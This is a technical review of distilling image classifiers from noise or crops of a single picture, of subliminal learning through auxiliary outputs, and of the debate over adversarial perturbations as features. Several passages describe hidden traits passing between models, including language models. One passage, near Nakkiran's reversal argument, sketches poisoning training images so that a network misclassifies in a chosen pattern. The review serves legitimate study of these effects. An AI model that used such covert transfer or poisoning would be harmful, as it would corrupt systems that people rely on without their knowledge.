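The count of d examples applies only to linear models. A deep network has far more weights than input values, and its output can change differently across regions of the input space. In their reply to Wallace, Ilyas and colleagues point out that d + 1 labelled points can determine a linear classifier but may not determine a deep one. As evidence, they cite a failed attempt to reconstruct ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, from its predictions on Gaussian noise.

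That attempt comes from Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. On MNIST, the number of images needed grows quickly as the network becomes more complex. For a one-layer network, 784 outputs are enough, whatever images they come from. For a network with two convolutional layers, which scan an image for small patterns, the student needed about 1,000 real digits to reach 95% accuracy. With Gaussian noise, it reached only 71% after 10,000 images. On CIFAR-10, noise lowered accuracy so much that Milli and colleagues found the results hard to interpret. The same type of convolutional student scored 11% after 10,000 noise images, barely above chance.

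The noise images were usable, but the teacher's outputs alone provided too little information about each one. In the same experiments, some students also received the teacher's gradient for each image, which lists how the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Students trained on ten noise images with gradients reached 84% accuracy on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. A gradient for a CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, while the usual output contains ten.

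Later results suggest that the failure with ResNet-18 can be overcome. Frank and Davis used Gaussian noise to train a ResNet-18 student to copy a larger network, ResNet-50, and the student reached 69.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. However, they matched the noise to CIFAR-10's average colours and selected 50,000 images to cover the teacher's classes as well as possible. They also distorted and blended the images during 400 passes, so the student had far more teacher outputs to learn from and the pixels were no longer independent.

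Even with this procedure, noise worked poorly on harder tasks. Networks trained on noise scored 22.1% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, 5.4% on the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, and 1.1% on telling aircraft models apart. Those trained on the computer-generated patterns scored 73.3%, 56.9% and 69.2% on the same tasks. More capable teachers were also harder to copy. With a teacher that scored 98.5% on CIFAR-10, the patterns gave 83.3%, and tripling the training time added more than seven points.

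### Crops of a single picture

In *The Augmented Image Prior*, Asano and Saeed (2021) made all the training images from a single large, busy photograph of, for example, a city street or a crowd of animals. They cut it into thousands of patches, which they rotated, stretched and recoloured. A teacher network supplied soft labels for the patches, and a student network with random starting weights trained on them.

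Students with the same architecture as their teachers reached 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and 73.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 95.3% and 78.1% for students trained on each dataset's own images. On ImageNet, a student trained on patches of the city street image reached 69.0%, half a point below its teacher, but it was considerably larger than the teacher. A narrower student, still larger than the teacher, reached 66.2%. The street image contained almost none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but when Asano and Saeed generated images that strongly activated the student's output for "panda", the results looked much like those from a network trained on real pandas.

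The choice of picture made a large difference. The next table compares four source images, using a smaller student than the one above.

| Source image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 69.3% | 19.5% |
| Photograph from the Hubble telescope | 88.2% | 39.7% |
| City street | 93.1% | 64.9% |
| Animals | 93.3% | 66.1% |

On ImageNet, the student reached 52.2% accuracy after 30 passes with patches of the city street, but only 0.1%, which is chance, with patches of noise. It learned much more from patches of a night sky, which has little in it besides dots, than from noise. Asano and Saeed found that pictures with more detail generally worked better. In the student's feature space, the patches lay close together in the middle and real CIFAR-10 images lay around them, so the student was extrapolating well beyond its training data.

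The amount of information in the labels mattered more as the number of classes grew. With hard labels alone, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 91.9% on CIFAR-10, from 68.7% to 60.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 69.0% to 43.8% on ImageNet.

### Recent results without real images

Current methods mostly start with noise or simple shapes and then use the teacher to improve them. *ZOPGA-KD* (2026), for example, starts with random noise and adjusts it using only the teacher's logits. Yavuz, Sarıyıldız and Larlus (2026) give the clearest large-scale comparison in *IDeaL*. They trained a student to copy the internal features of four ImageNet-trained teachers instead of the teachers' class scores. They then froze the student and trained a linear probe on its features to measure the result.

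| Images used to copy the teachers | ImageNet accuracy, 1,000 images | ImageNet accuracy, 1 million images |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 21.1% | 22.6% |
| Fractals | 28.0% | 32.7% |
| Dead leaves (random overlapping shapes) | 64.7% | 66.9% |
| Optimised dead leaves | 74.1% | 78.2% |
| Real ImageNet photographs | 72.6% | 83.2% |

These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones for noise, because a linear probe learns the classes from real labelled photographs. Some of the 22.6% for Gaussian noise may therefore come from the probe.

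A thousand times more noise added only 1.5 points, so a shortage of images does not explain the poor results from noise at this scale. Yavuz and colleagues attribute them to how the teachers process images. The teachers divide an image into patches and compare them with each other, and in pure noise the network represents all the patches similarly. The optimisation therefore changes the pixels to make the teachers' features differ as much as possible, both between patches of the same image and between images. It uses no labels and is not designed to make the images look realistic. With 1,000 images, the optimised images were slightly better training material than real photographs, but with a million, photographs were still five points ahead.

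## Learning a task from outputs that do not mention it

A student network can learn to recognise digits by copying outputs that do not represent any digit. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in 2025 with a small image classifier, as part of a study of similar effects in language models. They called the effect subliminal learning.

Of the network's 13 outputs, ten were ordinary class logits for the MNIST digits and three were auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The experiment had five steps.

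1. Give the teacher and the student the same random starting weights.
2. Train the teacher on MNIST with a loss that depends only on the ten class logits.
3. Feed images of random noise to the teacher and record its three auxiliary outputs for each one.
4. Train the student to produce the same three outputs on the same noise. The student never trains on a digit, a label or a class logit.
5. Test the student on real digits, using its ten class logits.

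In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report that the student classified over 50% of the digits correctly, whereas guessing would give 10%. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The average accuracy was 55.3%, but single runs ranged from 26% to 76%, so small differences between experiments with only a few runs are weak evidence of a real effect.

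### Why copying the auxiliary outputs helps

The network's hidden layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called its features. Two output heads use these same features. The class head computes the ten digit scores, and the auxiliary head computes the three meaningless outputs.

Training the teacher on digits changes its hidden layers, so its features change on every image, including noise. The untrained auxiliary head keeps its starting weights, but its outputs change because the features do. Since the student starts with the same weights as the teacher, any difference between their auxiliary outputs comes from the teacher's training on digits. Reducing that difference moves the student's hidden layers in the same direction as the teacher's moved.

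The student's class head never trains, so it has to use the new features with its starting weights. This works because the teacher's class head stays fairly similar to its own random starting version. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Through Noise* that the teacher's weights for each digit mostly grow during training, without changing direction much.

A model with four pixels and one feature shows the effect in a single step. The feature is the inner product of the pixel weights and the image. The class output equals the feature, and the auxiliary output is −2 times it. Both networks start with pixel weights of zero. Suppose training gives the teacher the weights (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5). Its class output is then 1 for the diagonal (1, 0, 0, 1) and −1 for the diagonal (0, 1, 1, 0).

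On the grey smudge (0.9, 0.1, −0.4, 0.6), the teacher's feature is 0.9 and its auxiliary output is −1.8, while the student's auxiliary output is 0. With squared loss and a step size of 0.1, the student's pixel weights change by 0.1 × (−1.8) × (−2) = 0.36 times the smudge. The student's class output is now 0.54 for the first diagonal and −0.11 for the second. Both have the right sign, although the student trained only to match the teacher's auxiliary output on the smudge.

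When the label was picked in advance, training on the smudge had the right effect only if the label happened to suit the image. The teacher's output gives a suitable target for any image. If every pixel in the smudge had the opposite sign, the target would be 1.8 and the student's weights would change in the same way. The auxiliary weight of −2 doesn't affect the direction of the step either, because it enters once through the teacher's output and once through the student's gradient, so its sign cancels. But if the student's auxiliary weight were 2 and the teacher's were −2, the step would push both class outputs the wrong way.

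Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for a teacher and student that start with the same weights. A single small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs cannot move the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever images the student trains on. The proof covers only the first step, and real training takes many.

At each step of the student's training, Kitkana and Arora therefore compared the gradient for copying the auxiliary outputs with the gradient that would have improved digit recognition. The two pointed in partly the same direction on 78% of the steps, but only very slightly. Their average cosine similarity was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

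To find out whether such a small overlap mattered, the researchers removed it from the student's update at every step where it was positive. The student still learned to match the auxiliary outputs about as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%, about what random guessing would give.

### The kernel form of the first step

Li and colleagues work out how one step on a noise image changes the student's scores for a digit. Let x be the digit, y its label, p the probabilities that the starting network gives it, and n the noise image. The kernel K(x, n) is now a table with a row and a column for each feature. Its entries give the inner products between the gradients of the features on x and the gradients of the features on n. W_z and W_h are the weights of the class head and the auxiliary head. Define

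M = W_z K(x, n) W_hᵀ,

where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a table.

1. The teacher takes one step of size η_T on the digit. This changes its auxiliary outputs on the noise image by about η_T Mᵀ(y − p).
2. The student, which still has the starting weights, takes one step of size η on the noise image to close this gap. This changes its class logits on the digit by about η M times the gap.
3. The total change in the student's class logits on the digit is therefore about

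η η_T M Mᵀ (y − p).

An ordinary training step on the digit would push the logits in the direction y − p. Multiplying this direction by M Mᵀ can stretch, shrink or tilt it but can't reverse it, because the inner product of y − p with the result is the squared length of Mᵀ(y − p), which is never negative. For small steps, training on the noise therefore lowers the student's loss on the digit or leaves it unchanged.

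In the four-pixel model, M is −2 times the inner product of the two images. M is −3 for the smudge and the first diagonal, and 0.6 for the smudge and the second diagonal. The squares, 9 and 0.36, are both positive.

The guarantee depends on the same M appearing twice. If the two networks started with different weights, each would have its own M, and the product of the two could point in any direction. The student's auxiliary outputs would also differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to digits.

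This derivation covers one step by the teacher on one digit and one step by the student on one noise image. Over many steps, part of the change keeps the form M Mᵀ. Li and colleagues argue that the rest averages out, assuming without proof that it has no consistent direction. Their measurements fit this argument, since the student's steps were noisy but mostly helped on digits, much as Kitkana and Arora found.

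### How many outputs and which images

The gap that the student learns from, η_T Mᵀ(y − p), contains only one number for each auxiliary output. With three outputs, a noise image can pass on at most three numbers, however many features the network has. The forum post *zroe1's shortform* reports a similar pattern inside a trained student, whose last hidden layer had about as many clearly changed directions as there were auxiliary outputs.

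In Li and colleagues' network, which had 100 features, accuracy rose sharply between one and ten auxiliary outputs and then levelled off. In the 512-feature network in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026), accuracy kept rising until there were about half as many auxiliary outputs as features, when it reached 92.6%. The number of useful outputs therefore seems to depend on the network. More noise images can make up for some of the missing outputs, because M is different for each image.

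Li and colleagues found that the student learned more from uniform and Gaussian noise than from real MNIST images. MNIST images with shuffled pixels worked worse than the real ones, and a constant grey image was among the worst. They suggest that noise varies in every direction, so it affects all the features, while digits vary in only some directions and leave parts of the kernel close to zero.

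This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The test images are also digits, so it isn't obvious why the student should need directions in which digits hardly vary. Noise also differs from MNIST in brightness and contrast, which could affect training. But these differences can't be the whole explanation, because shuffling leaves an image's brightness and contrast unchanged, and the shuffled digits did worse than the real ones.

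Brockers and colleagues got higher accuracy from a convolutional student with smooth, cloud-like noise than with independent pixel noise, so independent noise isn't the best choice for every network.

### Where in the network the student learns

The student's progress on digits has to come from its hidden layers, since its class head never trains. Li and colleagues confirmed this by freezing parts of the student. When they trained only the auxiliary head, accuracy stayed at 8.4%, the same as before training. When they froze both heads and trained only the hidden layers, it reached 73.1%, close to the 75.2% of an unrestricted student.

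Chauhan and Shah narrowed down where the learning happens in a network with two hidden layers and three auxiliary outputs. Freezing the first layer of weights lowered accuracy from 42.3% to 15.2%. Freezing the output layer, which contains both heads, lowered it only to 38.2%, a difference within the variation between runs.

The output layer hardly needs to change, but its starting weights matter a lot. In another set of runs, the normal student reached 64.3% accuracy. Using new random weights for the auxiliary outputs lowered this to 38.0%, and using them for the whole output layer lowered it to 9.3%.

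The student also fails if the teacher moves too far from the shared starting point. Chauhan and Shah trained the teacher on the digits with different step sizes.

| Teacher's step size | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 75.5% | 43.2% |
| 0.0001 | 91.9% | 56.8% |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 49.9% |
| 0.003 | 96.6% | 27.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.8% | 10.4% |

With the largest step size in the table, the student learned nothing, even though the teacher was still very accurate and its auxiliary outputs on real digits contained almost as much information about the correct class as those of a teacher whose student did well (1.79 bits, compared with 1.84). Chauhan and Shah conclude that the student can use this information only if its weights match the teacher's closely enough. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, found the same rise and fall in a network with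 six auxiliary outputs. The student has little to learn from a teacher whose weights have hardly changed, but the approximation behind the first-step guarantee no longer holds if they change too much.

Blank and colleagues had found that a student language model's learning could be explained by a fixed vector that it learns to add to its internal features. To test whether this explanation also holds for the image classifier, they trained only the student's biases, which are constants added at each layer. Accuracy on digits stayed near 10%, so the image classifier must learn in some other way.

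### Networks that share only their output heads

Brockers and colleagues tested which of the shared starting weights the student needs by giving one part of the student new random weights before training. Their networks had two hidden layers, 256 features and normally ten auxiliary outputs. The student trained for five rounds (epochs) of 60,000 new noise images each, and they averaged the results over 20 runs.

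New hidden layers lowered the student's accuracy, but the student still learned digits if there were enough auxiliary outputs. A new auxiliary head lowered accuracy much more. With a new class head, accuracy stayed at chance no matter how many auxiliary outputs there were.

In the most favourable case, with 500 auxiliary outputs and a million noise images per epoch, a student with hidden layers unrelated to its teacher's scored 96.82%, against the teacher's 96.86%. Brockers and colleagues froze the teacher's class head and the student's auxiliary head to keep the heads compatible. They summarise the theory as requiring both a shared auxiliary head and similar starting weights in the hidden layers for good accuracy, but this student reached it without similar starting weights.

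Algebra shows why the student's hidden layers can differ from the teacher's. Suppose a network has two features, a and b, and its auxiliary outputs are a + b and a − b. If the teacher's outputs for an image are 3 and 1, its features must be 2 and 1. A student with the same auxiliary head can match both outputs only by computing the same features, even if its hidden layers compute them differently. If the student also has the same class head, it will then give the same digit scores. If the student is trained on only the first output, it might compute 2 and 1, but 0 and 3 would fit equally well.

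With 256 features, 500 random auxiliary outputs are enough to determine all of them, while ten preserve only about 4% of the signal that separates the digits. The student, trained only on noise, also has to reproduce the teacher's features on digits, which isn't guaranteed.

The class head has to match for a different reason. Random initialisation is equally likely to assign any set of weights to any digit. Brockers and colleagues prove that a student with an unrelated class head therefore has an average accuracy of exactly one over the number of classes, however good its features are. Such a student may still have learned to separate the digits, for example by putting all the 3s in one class and all the 7s in another, but under the wrong names. If two of the ten names were right, it would score 20%.

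Brockers and colleagues then varied the number of auxiliary outputs and noise images, keeping the starting weights identical throughout. With a single auxiliary output, accuracy rose to a peak of about 83% as they added noise images, then declined. This was possible only because the student matched the output's raw value. If it had matched probabilities, the student would have learned nothing, because the probability of a single output is always 1.

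With only 1,000 noise images per epoch, adding auxiliary outputs raised accuracy to about 29%, where it levelled off even with thousands of outputs. Brockers and colleagues attribute this limit to noisy gradients. But they normally used 1,000 images for each training step. If they did so here, the student took only five steps in total and may have trained too little.

The student can have a different architecture from the teacher, as long as its head matches the teacher's. Students with one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher beat chance, and so did a convolutional student with about as many weights as its teacher, though their accuracy was well below the teachers'. Very narrow students couldn't reproduce the teacher's outputs, while very wide ones fitted the noise images they trained on but did worse on new noise.

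The effect was also weaker on harder tasks. Brockers and colleagues tested subsets of EMNIST with 2 to 47 classes. The teacher and student had 50 auxiliary outputs and shared heads, but different hidden layers. As the number of classes grew, the student's accuracy fell much faster than the teacher's, which stayed high.

Starting with identical weights doesn't guarantee that the student learns the task either. When Brockers and colleagues increased the number of features towards 10,000, the teacher remained accurate but the student's accuracy collapsed. The main cause was random drift in the student's auxiliary head during training. Freezing that head greatly slowed the decline.

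### Whether teacher and student must start alike

Li and colleagues call shared initialisation "a strict prerequisite" for subliminal learning, while Brockers and colleagues say closely matched starting weights aren't necessary. Their experiments conflict less than these claims do, because the two groups changed different parts of the network. In the table, "new" means the teacher and student had different random starting weights in that part.

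| Study | Hidden layers | Auxiliary head | Class head | Auxiliary outputs | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | same | same | same | 20 | 75.2% |
| Li and colleagues | new | probably new | probably new | 20 | 9.5% |
| Chauhan and Shah | same | same | same | 3 | 64.3% |
| Chauhan and Shah | same | new | same | 3 | 38.0% |
| Chauhan and Shah | same | new | new | 3 | 9.3% |
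| Brockers and colleagues | same | same | new | all numbers tested | about 10% |
| Brockers and colleagues | new | same | same | 500 | 96.8% |

Li and colleagues describe their second teacher only as trained "from a different initial state". This suggests that all its weights were different, including both heads. If so, the different class head alone was enough to reduce the student to chance accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether the hidden layers also had to match.

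Their mathematics proves that shared starting weights are sufficient for a helpful first step, but not that they are necessary for learning. Without them, the first step may be useless or harmful, but the student can still learn the teacher's features over many steps if it has enough auxiliary outputs. A better test would replace only the hidden layers in Li and colleagues' network and keep both heads. Brockers and colleagues' theory predicts that, with 20 auxiliary outputs for 100 features, the student would beat chance but do much worse than its teacher.

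In one experiment, Chauhan and Shah gradually moved the teacher's starting weights away from the student's. The student's accuracy fell as the two networks' features became less similar, with a correlation of 0.98. In another, the student copied the average auxiliary outputs of several teachers with different starting weights, and accuracy fell from 64.3% with one teacher to 19.8% with five. Both experiments changed the heads as well as the hidden layers, so neither shows which mattered.

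Evidence from small digit classifiers suggests that the student needs a class head close to the teacher's. Its hidden layers can start from unrelated weights if its auxiliary head also matches the teacher's and there are plenty of auxiliary outputs and noise images. With only a few auxiliary outputs, starting from the teacher's initial hidden weights makes a large difference. Even Brockers and colleagues' best student shared part of its initialisation with the teacher, because both heads were copied.

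Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that preferences could pass between language models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. When students trained on generated numbers, however, the effect was usually much weaker than between identical models.

### Copying only ordinary class outputs

Most classifiers have no auxiliary outputs, so Zhang and Chen tested whether a student could also learn a hidden change from ordinary class outputs. They trained a network on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with ten outputs for each. To make the teacher, they trained this network further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started from the original network and learned to copy only the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits. They measured how often the student confused trousers with sandals.

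In two small convolutional networks, the student learned almost none of the swap. In a very narrow network with four hidden units, the student made the swap about 41% as often as its teacher, and this share was smaller in wider networks. The teacher's weights had changed in all these cases, but this barely changed its digit outputs, so the student had little to copy.

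## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

A trained network can pass on what it has learned through images it alters, as well as through its outputs. Suppose someone uses a network to alter a photograph of a dog very slightly and labels the result "cat". A person still sees a dog with the wrong label, but a new network trained on thousands of images altered and labelled this way can learn to recognise real cats. Researchers disagree about whether the alterations contain patterns also found in real photographs of cats, or traces of the network that made them.

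### Perturbations and features

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a network misclassify it. The standard attack keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels in small steps that lower the loss for a chosen wrong class. After each step, it shrinks the total change if it exceeds a limit, ε. Perturbations made for one network often fool others too, which researchers call transfer.

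Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain this by the features networks rely on. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, shifted so that its average is zero. When the label y is either 1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker changes every image, within the limit ε, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test.

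For example, suppose a fixed pattern marks each of an image's 1,024 pixels with a plus or a minus. In pictures of cats, the plus pixels are on average 0.01 brighter than normal and the minus pixels 0.01 darker, on a scale from 0 to 1. In pictures of dogs, the reverse is true. Each pixel also varies independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a single pixel gives the right class only 54% of the time. But averaging every pixel's difference from normal, with the sign flipped for minus pixels, reduces the random variation to about 0.003, and the sign of the average gives the right class more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker can give a picture of a cat the average of a typical dog picture by darkening the plus pixels and brightening the minus pixels by 0.02, about five of the 255 steps between black and white.

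### Training on relabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain features like this.

1. Train a network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.
2. For each training photograph, choose a target class, either at random or by always taking the next class in a fixed order.
3. Perturb the photograph until the network assigns it to the target class, and label it with that class.
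4. Train a new network, from fresh random weights, on only these images and labels.
5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, the perturbation could have a length of at most 0.5, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each value by about two of the 255 steps. The table gives the new networks' test accuracies. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

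| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. Every picture labelled "deer" shows a cat, because "deer" follows "cat" in CIFAR-10's usual order. A network that learned from what the pictures show would call real cats deer and get almost everything wrong.

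The argument from these results has five steps:

1. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.
2. In the relabelled images, the robust features either don't predict the label or point to the wrong class.
3. Networks trained on these images still classify unaltered photographs far better than chance.
4. They must have learned this from the perturbations, and what they learned must also predict the class of real photographs.
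5. Real photographs therefore contain useful non-robust features, ordinary networks use them, and perturbations work at least partly by changing them.

This would also explain why perturbations made to fool one network can fool others, since networks trained on similar photographs would learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the next-class images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled the types that learned most from these images.

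### Faint traces of visible features

The second step is weaker than it looks when the target classes are random, because a perturbation can also shift a robust feature slightly, as Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage*. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by only 0.1. If the labels are assigned at random, the feature does not predict them at first. But the attack raises the feature by 0.1 on images labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 on images labelled "dog", so it then predicts the label slightly.

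To measure how much robust features contribute, Goh took ten features from a linear classifier that provably resists small perturbations and trained a new linear classifier on those features alone. After training on the random-target images, it classified 23.5% of real CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Goh compares this with a total accuracy of 88%, but that matches the figure for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure was 63.3%, so robust features account for about a quarter of the accuracy above chance, and perhaps more, since a linear test can miss some of them.

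Goh's classifier scored 6.8% on the next-class images, which is below chance. Ilyas and colleagues reply that they designed this version to deal with this problem. A cat labelled "deer" still has a strong cat feature after the attack, so any robust feature a network learns from it is misleading. Goh accepts that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the 43.7%.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

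*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial perturbations contain no useful features. Nakkiran trained a target network and ten others like it, then changed the attack so that each step lowered both the target network's loss for the wrong class and the other ten networks' average loss for the right class. The resulting perturbations fooled the target network but hardly any newly trained ones.

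Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of perturbation. The last two columns of the table give the new network's accuracy on unaltered photographs. The first counts the true class as correct, and the second counts the next class, which a network would predict if it had learned from the visible content.

| Limit on the perturbation | Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | True class | Next class |
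|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | standard | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Total change | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Change per pixel | standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Change per pixel | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they had never claimed that all adversarial perturbations come from useful features. They also saw the result as support for their account, because the perturbations that didn't transfer were the same ones that taught nothing. This seems right. They added that networks trained on the next-class images learn the faint patterns better than the visible content, but Nakkiran's figures show that this depends on the attack. When the attack limited how much each pixel could change, networks learned the visible content better,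 even with the standard perturbations.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Standard perturbations gave 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with next-class targets, while Nakkiran's kind gave 11.3% and 7.8%. The researchers could also tell the two kinds apart simply by applying the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. After these changes, the network still assigned the target class to 95.1% of the images with standard perturbations, but to only 3.9% of those with Nakkiran's kind, and most of the images with Nakkiran's kind went back to their true class.

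Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a useful non-robust feature. For any robust feature, there is another function that gives the same values on all real images but changes sharply when their pixels change slightly. This function counts as a useful non-robust feature, so every dataset has such features, and we learn nothing about a dataset from the fact that it has them. Ilyas and colleagues admit that their definition is too broad in a similar way, since it includes features made by adding a useless, fragile part to a robust one. But they argue that such features couldn't produce their results, because an attack would change only the useless part, and a network trained on the next-class images would learn the robust part with the wrong label.

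Small perturbations can also change a network's answers when the data have no fragile patterns. Nakkiran made images that were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A linear classifier can separate the black images from the white ones even if an attacker moves every pixel by almost 0.9. A ResNet-18 was also robust after a single pass through 10,000 of these images. But after it had trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, moving each pixel by 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image.

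Nakkiran also points out that the original result works in reverse. If perturbing cats towards "deer" and labelling them "deer" teaches a network to recognise real deer, then the same perturbed cats with their correct label, "cat", should teach it to classify real deer as cats. By this reasoning, someone who could perturb all of CIFAR-10's training images could make a network misclassify images in a pattern of their choosing about 43.7% of the time, even though every training image would look normal and have the right label.

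### Wrong labels on unaltered photographs

Wallace challenged the fourth step by getting a similar result without perturbing any images. A ResNet-18 trained for only two passes through CIFAR-10 classified 63.1% of the test photographs correctly. Wallace used it to label all 50,000 training photographs, discarded those it labelled correctly, and trained a new network on the remaining 18,768 with their wrong labels. The new network still classified 49.7% of the test photographs correctly.

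Wrong labels chosen at random don't have this effect. But a partly trained network chose Wallace's labels, and its mistakes depended on what it had learned. Wallace concludes that the labels therefore contained information about that network, and that both this experiment and Ilyas and colleagues' are an indirect kind of distillation, like teaching a network digits with clothing pictures that a digit network has labelled.

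Engstrom and colleagues accept the word "distillation" but say that the first network passes useful features to the new one. A moderately accurate network might associate green backgrounds with frogs, and so label a horse in a field "frog". A new network trained on that mistake would learn to associate green with frogs, which helps on real photographs because many frogs do appear against green backgrounds. They also note that the effect occurs between different architectures, so the new network can't simply be copying the old one's weights.

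Their other reply relies on Nakkiran's images. The target network's answers matched the labels on all of these images, as they had for the standard perturbations, but a new network learned almost nothing useful from them. Matching a trained network's answers is therefore not enough to make labels useful for training. However, Nakkiran chose images on which the target network's answers were unusual, so they were a poor sample of what it had learned. The result shows that the choice of images matters, but the knowledge could still have come from the network.

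### Whether the signal belongs to the data or the network

Ilyas and colleagues interpret the signal as a regularity in photographs that the first network helps find, while Wallace interprets it as the first network's knowledge, passed on through the images and labels. These explanations are hard to separate because the first network got its knowledge from photographs. To distinguish them, an experiment has to change either the regularity or the network's knowledge while keeping the other fixed.

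A tiny example from Wallace shows that perturbations can pass on more than useful features. Wallace gave random labels to 32 random points in a square, trained a small network until it had memorised them all, and perturbed each point until the network classified it differently. A second network trained on the perturbed points and their wrong labels classified 23 of the original 32 correctly, compared with 16 expected from guessing. Because no feature predicts random labels on new data, this success must reflect what the first network had memorised.

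Another way is to make the perturbations with a network that has barely been trained. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (2023) proves that for a two-layer network with random or nearly random weights, a linear classifier can sort the perturbations by label. A classifier trained on perturbations of training images also worked on perturbations of test images. The attack uses the labels, so the perturbations can encode them even if the network has learned almost nothing about the photographs. But sorting perturbations is much easier than recognising unaltered photographs. If training on perturbations from an untrained network also enabled a new network to recognise unaltered photographs, the fourth step of the argument would fail.

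Nakkiran's experiment tests whether the signal is specific to one network. If it were, a new network should learn as well from perturbations that fool only the original network as from perturbations that also fool others. It doesn't, so it must be learning something that independently trained networks share. This suggests that the signal comes from the data, although networks of similar design may also share tendencies that don't.

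Results are more mixed when the learning method changes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built one version of CIFAR-10 containing only robust features and another containing only non-robust ones. They trained networks on each version with four methods, one that uses labels and three that don't, and measured the accuracy of a linear probe trained on each network's representations. They then divided each accuracy by the one the same method achieved on ordinary photographs. The lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.79 for the robust features and 0.31 for the non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. But they had extracted these features from networks trained with labels, so it is not surprising that the features work less well with other methods. They can still be regularities in real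 photographs that other methods make little use of.

### Why perturbations can contain training images

A linear model with four input pixels shows how perturbations pass on what a network has learned. Suppose the first network has the weights (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5), which separate the two diagonals. The perturbation that raises its output most is a multiple of these weights.

Adding 0.1 times the weights to one copy of the grey smudge (0.9, 0.1, −0.4, 0.6) gives (0.95, 0.05, −0.45, 0.65), which we label 1. Subtracting the same amount from another copy gives (0.85, 0.15, −0.35, 0.55), which we label −1. With squared loss and a step size of 1, a new model that starts from zero adds the first image to its weights and subtracts the second. The smudge cancels out, leaving weights of (0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The new model outputs 0.2 for one diagonal and −0.2 for the other, both with the right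 sign.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They assume that the training images are nearly perpendicular, meaning that the inner product of any two is close to zero. After long training, the network's answer for a new image z is the sign of

Σ λₙ yₙ (xₙ · z),

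where xₙ and yₙ are the training images and labels, and each λₙ is a positive number. The best perturbation is then a multiple of Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ. It may look like noise, but it is a weighted sum of the training images.

When a second network is trained on the perturbed images, its answer has two parts, one from the visible images and their assigned labels and one from the perturbations. The perturbation part always has the same sign as the first network's answer. If the labels are random, the visible images' contributions mostly cancel as the number of images grows, so the perturbations determine the answer. The exceptions are test images that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

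The result is stronger when the perturbations are added to random noise, because it has no such exceptions. With enough pixels and enough noise images, the second network agrees with the first on any given image with a probability of at least 99.99%. However, the proof requires the number of pixel values to exceed the square of the number of noise images, which would allow at most 55 noise images at CIFAR-10's image size. The effect seems to extend well beyond this limit. In an artificial test with 10,000 noise images of 10,000 values each, the second network reached 99% accuracy, compared with 50% for noise without perturbations.

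In that test, even the first network was trained on noise with random labels. There was no general pattern to learn, so the perturbations passed on individual examples that the network had memorised. Kumano and colleagues present their theory as support for the idea that perturbations contain class features, but it fits Wallace's account equally well, because in their formula the first network's knowledge is a weighted sum of its training images.

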